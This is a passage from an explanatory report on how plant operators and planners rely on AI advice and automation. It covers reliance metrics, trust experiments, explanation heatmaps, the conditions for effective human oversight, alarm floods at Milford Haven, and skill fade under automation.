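under-reliance = 12 / 80 = 15%

over-reliance = 9 / 20 = 45%

The inspector followed 77 of the 100 recommendations. Another inspector could follow the same number but accept 15 of the wrong ones, which would raise over-reliance to 75%. The plant would not notice the difference if it recorded only how often people agreed with the system.

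When there are only two possible answers, refusing wrong advice always gives the right one. The first inspector therefore judged 68 + 11 = 79 parts correctly, one fewer than the system alone, because the inspector refused wrong advice on 11 parts but right advice on 12. Refusing right advice matters more as a system improves. If the advice were right on 95 parts, an inspector who caught all five errors but also refused five right answers would do no better than the system alone.

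The table does not show what the inspector would have decided without advice. Most experiments therefore ask for a judgement first, show the advice and then let the person change the answer. For the same 100 parts, this might give:

| First judgement | Advice | Parts | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |

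*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines two measures that use this extra information. Relative AI reliance is the share of the person's mistakes that they correct after right advice, here 8 / 20 = 40%. Relative self-reliance is the share of their right answers that they keep despite wrong advice, here 11 / 14 = 79%. Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start, because these do not clearly show reliance (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023).

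The advice changed the inspector's answer from right to wrong in only three of the nine cases behind the 45% over-reliance figure. In the other six, the inspector had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. More errors came from the 12 corrections that the inspector rejected, so training this inspector to be more sceptical would probably make the results worse.

Every few months, a plant can collect these figures by giving inspectors a set of old parts with known defects. Ordinary production records are less useful because people usually re-examine rejected parts but not accepted ones. The plant should also count missed defects separately from needless rejections, since one may cost far more than the other.

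### The simulated pasteurisation plant

Much of the research on trust in industrial automation began with a simulated dairy. Participants ran a plant that had to heat milk enough to make it safe without spoiling it, and they could control parts of the process by hand or leave them on automatic. The experimenters made the milk feed pump work badly, then tracked what participants thought of the automation and how often they used it.

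Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported in 1996 that trust in automation depended mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Participants used the automation when they trusted it and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. They also watched it less closely when they trusted it more, which saves effort but makes a new fault easier to miss.

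Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. In the compressor example, false warnings after greasing could therefore make operators doubt the system's vibration diagnosis too, even though the vibration rule is sound. They would probably still trust the separate controller that cuts the power.

In a 1992 experiment with the same kind of plant, John Lee and Moray studied how trust changes over time. The pump faults included a temporary one and a persistent one. Trust fell after a fault and was slow to recover, even once the plant ran well again. Engineers who correct a rule should therefore not expect operators to use it normally right away.

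In 1994 Lee and Moray studied operators' confidence in manual control alongside their trust in the automation. Participants generally used the automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and worked by hand when they trusted themselves more. So two operators who both rate their trust in the system at 7 out of 10 may behave differently if one rates their own skill at 5 and the other at 9. Participants also tended to stay with whichever mode they were already using.

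Letting people decide when to rely on the system is sensible if they know how good they are themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* argues that people who overestimate their own competence can fail to rely on a system when they should. A plant may therefore need to show operators their own past results as well as the system's.

The dairy experiments used a laboratory simulation with frequent decisions and faults. A compressor operator may see only one real bearing fault in several years, and so has much less experience to learn from. Taking manual control of a pump is also quicker than replacing a system's diagnosis with one's own.

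### Trust that matches capability

In 2004 Lee and Katrina See reviewed this research and argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than as much trust as possible. They used the term "calibration" for how closely a person's trust matches the system's capability. People are likely to misuse a system they trust too much, and to leave a useful one idle if they trust it too little.

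Operators' trust should match the system's accuracy on each kind of diagnosis, as well as its average accuracy. Suppose the compressor system is right in 95% of its outer-ring diagnoses and 60% of its cage-damage diagnoses, and makes equally many of each. An operator who expects any diagnosis to have a 78% chance of being right is almost correct overall, but trusts the outer-ring diagnoses too little and the cage diagnoses too much. Lee and See used the term "resolution" for how well differences in trust follow differences in capability. They also wanted trust to be specific, so that it attaches to a particular function and changes when that function gets better or worse.

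People can base their trust in the system on its performance (how well it has worked), its process (how it reaches its conclusions) and its purpose (what its designers built it to do). For example, an operator who knows that the rules cover only bearings will not treat the lack of a warning as evidence that the coupling is sound.

Experience alone often gives operators a misleading picture of how well a system performs. *Data in context* (Müller, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) describes how an operator who checks chocolate bars for distortion only after the packaging machine stops will overestimate how often distortion causes the stops. In the same way, an operator who inspects the bearing only after a warning sees every false alarm but none of the faults the system missed. That operator may come to trust the warnings too little and be too confident that the bearing is sound when there is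 no warning.

### Planners who change the computer's answer

Production planning provides better evidence about overrides in daily work. A demand-forecasting program predicts how much of a product customers will buy, and a planner can change the number. The company records both figures, so it can later compare each with actual sales. Nobody can make such a direct comparison for a compressor that the crew stopped in time.

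In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. Upward changes were much less successful than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

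The difference in size probably arises because a planner usually needs a definite reason, such as a promotion or the loss of a customer, to make a large change. A small change, such as raising a forecast from 1,000 to 1,030, often reflects only a feeling that the number is low, but the company still pays for the planner's time.

In 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha reported a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a program that recommended stock decisions. The merchants' overrides reduced profit on average but increased it for products in the growth stage. This fits the idea that people can add most when a product has little sales history. For an older part with years of steady sales, the program already has most of the useful information.

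Workers may also override a system because its instructions are hard to carry out. In 2022 Jiankun Sun, Dennis Zhang and colleagues described Alibaba Group warehouses where an algorithm prescribes a box for each order and the sequence in which to pack the items. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information that the algorithm lacked and a better solution. At other times the prescribed arrangement was too awkward to pack, so they used a larger box.

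The researchers changed the algorithm to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, workers switched boxes for 23.8% of the targeted packages instead of 29.5%, and average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. The improvement came from making the instructions easier to follow, though managers might have treated the switching as disobedience.

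These studies support overrides that bring in new information, but give less support for adjustments based on a general feeling. Müller and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies in which formal methods of combining information were on average 10% more accurate than people's informal judgement. They add that operators can perceive some states of a production process that cannot be measured, so the algorithm's data is incomplete.

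Sudden changes are another exception. Piller, Nitsch and van der Aalst point out in *Hybrid Intelligence in Next Generation Manufacturing* that demand-forecasting algorithms failed early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when shoppers suddenly bought far more pasta and toilet paper. Even many years of past sales data contained no such event. A planner had good reason to override the forecasts then, but would need new reasons to keep overriding them for years afterwards.

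### Heatmaps on an inspection line

Designers often hope that explanations will help people tell right advice from wrong. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested this with workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Each worker had 35 minutes to inspect images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. An AI system gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 suggested a defect.

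The researchers randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image where the system suspects a defect. Everyone also saw a picture of a faultless board. The researchers excluded six workers who ran out of time and two who had not done the task properly, which left 48 with an average of 13.8 years' experience.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | System alone |
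|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Average error rate | 11.4% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good and defective boards, and the error rates in the table are 100% minus balanced accuracy. The difference of 7.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0. Workers in both groups took about five seconds per board, so the heatmaps did not slow them down.

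The last two rows suggest that heatmaps improved both kinds of reliance, but there is much less evidence that they helped workers overrule wrong scores, because the system's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards. Workers with heatmaps overruled an average of 4.8 of those five scores, compared with 4.3 for workers without them. Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer correct scores, about three with heatmaps and 13 without.

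Senoner and colleagues did not include a group that worked without the system, so the experiment did not measure how much the AI helped overall. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the system alone, and those who also saw heatmaps did about as well as the system. Defects were also more common in the experiment than in normal production. Even so, few experiments in this field have tested experienced workers on a task copied from their own job.

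A second experiment, with 113 American radiologists, gave a less favourable result. They looked for lung lesions in 50 X-ray images, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the system's correct advice than those without (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled less of its wrong advice (50.8% against 57.7%). Senoner and colleagues report no statistical test for the difference in overruling, and the system was again wrong on only about five images, so chance could explain it.

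### Later tests of explanations

The gain at Siemens is unusually large. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 33 studies in which people chose between set answers. Adding an explanation to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If inspectors' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, this would be a gain of 0.9 points. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 standard deviations and could have been due to chance. Haag found no reliable difference between explanations that highlight important inputs, show similar examples or describe what would change the answer.

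An increase in appropriate reliance does not prove that people have become better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of explanations did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

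People can become more accurate by following all advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose an explanation makes the car-part inspector follow both right and wrong advice 5 percentage points more often. With 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, the inspector gains four right answers and loses one. Accuracy rises by three percentage points, though the inspector is no better at telling good advice from bad. If half the advice were wrong on a new type of part, the same explanation would not raise accuracy.

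Other experiments have found a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were more likely to correct their own mistakes than people who saw explanations that only listed important features. They were also less likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

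### How an explanation can support a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. According to Müller and colleagues, people who receive automated decision support in process control often fail to cross-check it, especially when the degree of automation is high. An explanation can make this worse because reading it feels like checking the output.

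For example, an operator who checks the compressor's rule trace line by line confirms the reasoning but does not find out whether the temperature probe has drifted.

A heatmap can lead an inspector to dismiss a correct warning by highlighting the wrong place. Suppose the system correctly flags a circuit board as defective, but the heatmap highlights a scratch on the left when the defect is a missing component on the right. The inspector may decide that the scratch is harmless and accept the board without finding the missing component.

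Müller's *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?* reports an experiment in which participants decided whether to keep or discard imperfect chocolate bars. Heatmaps made them discard more bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer with small, conspicuous ones. This happened only when participants relied on the heatmap without inspecting the original image. A designer could therefore show the plain image first and add the heatmap a few seconds later, although Müller did not test this.

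The explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) criticises papers on industrial inspection for showing that a heatmap covers "the right region" without testing whether those pixels affect the prediction. Engineers can test this by covering the highlighted area and running the model again. If the score hardly changes, the heatmap does not explain the prediction.

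Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any conclusion. One condition in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* used explanations from ChatGPT, which was given the verdict in its prompt and asked to explain in fewer than 50 words why a review was genuine or deceptive. A maintenance assistant that writes its reasons after choosing a diagnosis could likewise defend a wrong one, so a technician needs a link to the reading or manual page behind each reason.

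Showing people several possible answers does not solve the problem either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two leading answers on questions where it had low confidence. Seeing these answers improved their accuracy considerably when the model was right, but not significantly when it was wrong. In another condition, participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. They showed less sign of over-reliance, but on the questions the model got right, they scored 25.1 percentage points lower than those who saw the two answers.

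### Choosing a remedy

Engineers have several ways to improve reliance without changing the system's conclusions. The table compares five of them.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show past reliability by type of case | Follows from Lee and See's account; little direct evidence from plants | Recording true outcomes for long enough |
| State the system's uncertainty | Mixed results | Checking that the stated probabilities are accurate |
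| Ask for the person's judgement first | Fairly good, mainly from novices | Time on every decision |
| Train people on the system's failures | One small process-control experiment found more checking | Simulator time and realistic cases |
| Require a reason for an override | Useful for correcting rules; effect on decisions unknown | Typing, and pressure to agree |

Showing operators how often each diagnosis has been right in the past helps with poor resolution. A line such as "cage damage: right in 12 of the last 20 cases" gives the operator a reason to check this diagnosis more carefully than an outer-ring one. The plant must display the number of cases as well as the percentage, because 12 out of 20 could easily come from a system that is right half the time. It also has to restart the count when an engineer changes the rule.

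Uncertainty is easier to display if the system already calculates it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people relied more on right advice and less on wrong advice once the screen also showed the AI system's confidence. The same people had already worked with the system without this information, so practice may explain part of the change. Raees and Papangelis list the display of uncertainty among the measures with no clear effect. The displayed figures also have to be accurate, as they do when a plant uses them to decide which cases to send to a person.

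Asking people to think before they see the advice has better support. Raees and Papangelis classify cognitive forcing (designs that make people engage with a problem before accepting an answer) as helpful. They also report good results from second opinions. But if an inspector on a production line judges 5,000 parts a shift and a separate first judgement takes five seconds, the method adds almost seven hours of work. A plant could use it for a random sample of parts and for expensive decisions, such as stopping the compressor.

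Training can show people failures they would rarely see at work. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 participants diagnose faults in a process-control simulation with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. An instructor at the compressor could train operators with a drifted temperature probe, a bearing with a different number of balls and a fault that no rule covers. Operators would then learn where to look, whereas a general warning that "the system can make mistakes" does not help them choose between two diagnoses.

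Requiring a reason for an override also gives engineers information they can use to tune the rules, as they did at the blast furnaces that Bettinger and colleagues described. However, if refusing takes a minute of typing and accepting takes one click, a tired operator has an incentive to accept. A short list of reasons with a free-text field reduces this effort. The plant can also ask for a reason after a random sample of acceptances, which would show how often people accepted advice without looking at the evidence.

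Fildes and colleagues found that small changes to demand forecasts often did harm, so a company could let planners make large changes freely but require a specific reason for a small one. The same rule would be unwise for bearing diagnoses, because an operator who has just heard a new rattle may not be able to describe it in a form.

A plant that can adopt only one of these measures should first find out which mistake its staff make. The inspector who rejects 12 of 20 corrections needs to see the system's past results compared with their own. Someone who abandons right answers whenever the system disagrees needs to make a judgment before seeing the system's advice, and may also need training with examples where that advice is wrong.

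### What plant staff report

Little research examines how people in industrial plants describe their own trust. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants were novices, often recruited online. Seven studies simulated the AI system instead of building one. According to Pereira and colleagues, existing reviews have found that research on human-centred manufacturing does not sufficiently address workers' trust, autonomy, motivation and stress. Dvorak, Kopp and colleagues write in *Explainable AI* that few studies have examined when explanations help in practice, although some scholars consider explanations an important reason for companies to adopt AI.

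Most experiments assume that people are free to follow or refuse each piece of advice and want only to get the answer right, which is often not the case in industrial work. A planner may have 2,000 forecasts to review by noon, and an operator may have to follow a system they distrust because the plant no longer employs anyone who can do the diagnosis by hand. Both would appear in the records as relying on the system.

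The consequences of a mistake also affect how much people rely on a system. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people accept wrong advice less readily when they have something to lose. A participant in an online study might lose a small bonus, while a furnace operator who cools the iron too far may have to explain a frozen furnace. Klinger and colleagues found that operators ran their furnaces hotter than necessary for this reason. More trust in the temperature forecast might not change that as long as the operator takes the blame for a freeze and the company pays for the extra coke.

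The few direct accounts from industry suggest that people want to be able to check a system. Several operators at the Silverline factory were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI, and managers in the chat and dashboard experiment were more willing to rely on chat if they could verify its answers elsewhere. These remarks come from particular groups and may not represent practitioners in general. Still, when an operator refuses good advice, an engineer can ask what the operator would have needed to see to accept it.

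## Making human oversight able to stop a wrong decision

An operator who judges advice well may still be unable to stop a wrong decision, because the warning comes too late or the stop button has no effect. Managers should therefore test oversight as they would test any other protective equipment.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person can do this only if four conditions hold:

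- Causal power: the person can change what the system does, or at least the effects of what it does.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which takes attention as well as freedom to act.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests such as production.

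An operator with a broken stop button cannot stop a wrong decision, however good the display is. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a pseudo-option because it seems to give the person influence but makes no difference. A button that halts the whole production line is a real option, even though operators dislike pressing it.

The table turns the conditions into checks for the compressor's control room.

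| Condition | Check | How the compressor could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Press the stop button during a planned shutdown and time the result | The button sends its signal through the program it is meant to stop |
| Epistemic access | Replay an old fault with one false reading and see whether the operator finds it | Every screen takes its temperature from the same probe |
| Self-control | List the operator's other duties at the quietest and busiest hours | One person watches three units and answers the telephone at 4 a.m. |
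| Fitting intentions | Compare what a stop and a failure each cost the operator personally | A bonus depends on hours without a stop |

Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because this depends on the machine. Their conditions come from philosophy and earlier research, not from measurements in plants, so people can use the checks to find gaps in oversight but not to predict how many failures that oversight will prevent.

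Some measures improve one condition but weaken another. An operator who must file a report after each override may pay closer attention, but may also let a wrong recommendation stand because they can't explain their objection well in writing. A shift supervisor who must both meet a production target and oversee the system has conflicting duties. The plant can reduce this conflict by also letting a maintenance engineer, whose work is not judged by output, order a stop.

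European law requires effective human oversight of some AI systems, but requiring it does not ensure that people can do it. Sterz and colleagues cite Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policy documents and wanted evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them. In a control room, a timed exercise can provide some of that evidence.

### Time to respond and time to damage

Oversight protects a machine only if the whole response is shorter than the time the fault takes to do damage:

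```
notice + understand + decide + act  <  time to damage
```

Engineers should measure both times from the moment the fault first becomes detectable. The next table does this for three compressor faults. The 4.6 hours for bearing wear comes from the earlier vibration trend, and the other times are invented.

| | Bearing wear | Loss of cooling | Broken bearing cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 min | 1 min | 5 s |
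| Understand | 20 min | 6 min | 20 s |
| Decide | 30 min | 5 min | 10 s |
| Act | 5 min | 2 min | 5 s |
| Total response | 60 min | 14 min | 40 s |
| Time to damage | 4.6 hours | 15 min | 10 s |

The operator has more than three hours to spare with bearing wear, but the average response to a loss of cooling comes only one minute before the limit. If response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four minutes, the operator will be too late in about 40% of cooling failures.

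The separate times show where an improvement would help. The operator spends most of the five minutes for deciding on the phone to the supervisor. If the operator is allowed to stop the machine without calling, the average response falls to 10 minutes and about 11% of responses come too late. Showing the cooling-water flow beside the temperature might reduce the time to understand from six minutes to two. The average response would then fall to six minutes, and only about 1% of responses would be late.

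No such change can save a compressor with a broken cage. Suppose the system recognises the fault at once and displays a request to stop the machine. The operator takes five seconds to notice the request, ten to read it and five to confirm. The machine is wrecked halfway through those 20 seconds, although the diagnosis was correct and the operator did nothing wrong. A protective action this urgent has to run without approval.

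Approval can also fail because requests queue up. If one disturbance produces five requests and each takes three minutes to check, the operator answers the last one after 15 minutes, which is too late for a loss of cooling. Approval also fails when the system does not detect a fault, because the operator then receives no request.

The time to damage from a wrong command is counted from when the equipment carries it out. If the system lowers the compressor's load unnecessarily, the operator can notice an hour later and raise it again. If it starts the standby compressor while a fitter has the casing open, someone may be hurt immediately. The operator can check the load change afterwards, but the start-up needs a check beforehand and a physical lock on the motor's power supply.

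### The hardest cases without the practice

The response times in the table assume an operator who still knows how to diagnose and run the machine. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation tends to remove this ability. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can, then leave people the tasks they cannot automate. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it cannot handle a situation.

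Taking over requires practised skill. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new setting with few actions and little overshoot, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. The resulting mistakes create extra work when something is probably already wrong with the process.

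Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades. People recall facts more easily when they use them often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

Automation can quickly reduce a crew's practice at handling disturbances. Suppose a plant has 200 disturbances a year and five shift crews, so each crew handles 40. If an automatic system takes over 95% of them, each crew is left with two a year. These two are likely to be among the most difficult, because the system has handled the others.

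An operator who takes over also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the plant was doing. An operator who has to intervene at once in an automated plant does not have this time. The six minutes for understanding a loss of cooling may therefore be enough for an operator who has just been adjusting the compressor, but too short for one who was doing paperwork.

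Experiments on attention have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Requiring the operator to write down readings every hour does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

An operator cannot check every decision of a program that calculates faster and from more data than a person can. Bainbridge concluded that people can only judge whether the program's decisions seem acceptable overall. If they must check the details, the program has to work by a method and at a speed they can follow, even when another method would be more efficient.

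Automatic control can hide a developing fault. Suppose a seal inside the compressor leaks a little more each day. The controller keeps the outlet pressure at 7 bar by opening the inlet valve further, so the pressure reading does not change for weeks. Once the valve is fully open, the pressure starts to fall, and the operator takes over a machine with no spare capacity. Someone adjusting the valve by hand would have noticed the trend. Engineers can add an alarm that alerts the operator when the valve position is unusual for the load.

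*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on other people's studies, and it does not measure how often automated plants have this problem. Its reasoning also depends on failures being rare, because operators who have to help a system several times a day stay in practice. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems, whose operators rarely step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

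### The Hoogovens hot strip mill

Steelworks had met these problems before expert systems reached industry. A 1976 report examined the operators' work at the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens' computer-controlled hot strip mill, where a series of rolls squeezes red-hot slabs into thin strip.

Woods cites three problems from the report. Performance suffered when the machine controlled its interaction with people. Automation left operators with responsibility but no real authority, because nobody had designed for their new role as supervisors. It was also unclear how operators would keep the skill to take over from the computer.

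If steel strip leaves the rolls at 10 metres a second, an operator who hesitates for five seconds over a doubtful roll setting lets 50 metres through. Waiting can spoil more steel than intervening needlessly, but both can spoil some. A manager who blames the operator for both mistakes is holding the operator responsible without providing a way to choose correctly in time.

Woods gives no measurements from Hoogovens. The case shows that the difficulties arose in a working plant, but not how much steel the plant lost because of them or how often other mills had them.

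### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, looked for the pattern Bainbridge had predicted. They combined 18 experiments and ranked the automation in each by degree, which rises when automation does more within any of the four stages described earlier or extends to later stages.

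With a higher degree of automation, people performed better in routine operation and had less work. They were also less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. Measuring only normal production would therefore show the benefits of automation without revealing these problems.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common failures are. Suppose each decision has a score out of 100, and more automation raises the routine score from 80 to 90 but lowers the score during failures from 70 to 40. If the automation fails in 1% of decisions, the average rises from 79.9 to 89.5. More automation lowers the average only when failures affect more than 25% of decisions. But if a single bad decision during a failure can destroy the machine, the average is a poor measure of whether the design is safe.

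Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that engineers can use such experiments to predict performance in a complex workplace. In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, they argue that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind, so results from a simple task do not apply to a control room, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts and people. They prefer to study realistic work first and draw design principles from it.

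In a 2020 paper, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that licensed nuclear operators working in a full control-room simulator did not show the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the effect.

Part of the difficulty is that few control-room studies can recruit enough crews. If greater automation lowered the share of crews who handle a failure correctly from 90% to 70%, researchers would need about 60 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller study that finds no difference may therefore have missed a serious one. The laboratory experiments have more participants, but most of these people lack an operator's training and have never worked as a crew.

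The laboratory results justify testing how crews respond when a compressor's diagnosis program is wrong, but not rejecting automation. Engineers can replay an old fault on a simulator, make the program report the wrong cause, and record how long crews take to find the right one. They should include at least one failure the crew does not expect, because people who know a test is coming will check more than usual.

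### The alarms at Milford Haven

Even operators with authority and experience can lose access to the facts they need. On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, flammable liquid escaped and exploded. It came from the pipework of the flare, which burns off unwanted gas.

In *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive reports that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The displays did not give operators the overview of the process they needed, and too many alarms made their response less effective. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

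According to the regulator's full investigation report, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion. If they shared the alarms equally, each had a new one every 4.7 seconds. If an operator needs 30 seconds to read an alarm and decide what it means, the two could have dealt with about 43 of the 275. They would have had to pick out any alarm about the vessel that was filling up from all the others.

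A British industry guideline, EEMUA 191, later suggested that an operator should be able to manage fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major disturbance. Engineers call a much higher rate an alarm flood. Floods usually happen because engineers set each alarm separately. When a compressor stops, for example, its low speed, low flow, low outlet pressure and low motor current can each set off an alarm, although the operator needs only one message.

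Even with a complete list of alarms, the refinery's operators would still have had a false valve reading. An overview comparing the liquid entering a vessel with the liquid leaving it could have shown them that nothing was flowing through a valve reported as open. The Health and Safety Executive also lists inadequate maintenance and a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed as factors in the explosion. Fewer alarms would have given the operators a better chance of preventing it, but the investigation does not show whether they would have succeeded.

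### Fewer alarms

Engineers can begin by removing every alarm that requires no action. They can then group alarms with a common cause, so that when the compressor stops, one message appears and the others move to a list. In a plant with 2,000 alarms, reviewing each for 20 minutes would take one engineer about 670 hours, or four months. The plant has to repeat part of the review whenever equipment changes.

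Grouping can hide a second fault. If the low outlet pressure alarm is always hidden under "compressor stopped", nobody will notice if a pipe bursts at the same time and empties the system. The alarms should therefore be grouped only under a set condition, such as pressure falling at a normal rate, and the full list has to remain available. Milford Haven and Bainbridge's warning about a proliferation of flashing red lights support having fewer alarms in general, but a plant still has to replay its own past disturbances to find out whether a particular grouping rule keeps the alarms that matter.

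### Practice on the plant and on a simulator

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If half an hour of manual control in a 12-hour shift uses 3% more energy during that time, the shift's total energy use rises by about 0.13%. The risk of a mistake on a working plant is a bigger concern than the extra energy, so crews should practise during steady operation with the safety shutdown system active.

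Operators can also practise diagnosis without the system. Once a week, a crew could write down a diagnosis from the compressor's current readings before opening the system's report. This takes no production time. Because the machine is usually healthy, the exercise keeps operators familiar with normal behaviour but rarely lets them practise responding to a fault.

Recent evidence that skills fade with AI help comes from outside industry. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors examined different patients in the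 two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall.

In a randomised experiment in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to work with an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, the developers with AI averaged 50% and those without it 67%. The developers with AI learned less of a new skill, whereas the doctors may have lost an existing one. A plant has both problems, because new operators arrive while experienced ones fall out of practice. Neither study shows how fast a compressor operator's skill declines, or how much weekly practice would prevent it.

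A simulator lets crews practise faults that would be too dangerous to create on the plant. Bainbridge thought a very simple one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and pictures of the control panel were enough for some faults that look steady and recognisable. If the operator must recognise a trend, the simulation has to change over time. To learn fast, accurate reactions, operators need a close copy of the plant, which costs far more to build and keep up to date.

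Training can be expensive even with a cheap simulator. Two days a year for five crews of four people take 40 working days, and somebody has to cover their shifts. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. An instructor might simulate a fault without telling the crew what it is and watch how they narrow down the causes. Bainbridge also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

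### A second reviewer

The plant can ask a second person to check a proposed action. Suppose an operator wrongly approves 20% of faulty proposals. If a second reviewer has the same error rate and judges independently, only 4% of faulty proposals will get past both. But if the second reviewer sees the first approval and copies it half the time without checking, 12% will get through.

A person checking someone else's decision should form a judgement before seeing the first person's answer, ideally from a different measurement, just as they should when checking a system's advice. A junior technician may find it harder to contradict a supervisor than a program.

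A second review takes time and adds work. If it takes six minutes, the average response time to the loss of cooling rises from 14 to 20 minutes, and most responses come too late. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. A plant should use second reviews only for actions that are expensive, hard to undo and not urgent, such as restarting a compressor after a bearing failure.

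### Stopping automatically

Bainbridge recommended stopping automatically when stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary whatever it cost. She thought engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of a failure are unacceptable.

The main cost is needless stops. Suppose an automatic stop prevents one compressor failure every 20 years. At the earlier prices, each prevented failure saves 560,000 euros, which averages 28,000 euros a year. If the system also stops the compressor needlessly once every two years, that costs an average of 20,000 euros a year, and the automatic stop is just worth having. With one needless stop a year, the cost is 40,000 euros, and only a danger to people or other equipment would justify the automatic stop.

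Automatic stopping also requires a state that is safe for the whole plant. If the compressor supplies the air that moves valves elsewhere, stopping it could disable equipment that another crew needs. A blast furnace is difficult to restart, and an aircraft cannot shut down in flight. For such processes, engineers have to automate stabilising the system or make its failures slow enough for people to handle.

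The case for an automatic stop rests mainly on the time calculation. For faults that develop in seconds, this calculation is stronger evidence than any of the experiments. It does not apply in the same way to slow faults. An operator with four hours to consider a worn bearing can use information that the shutdown system lacks, such as when the standby compressor will be ready.

### Government guidance for plants

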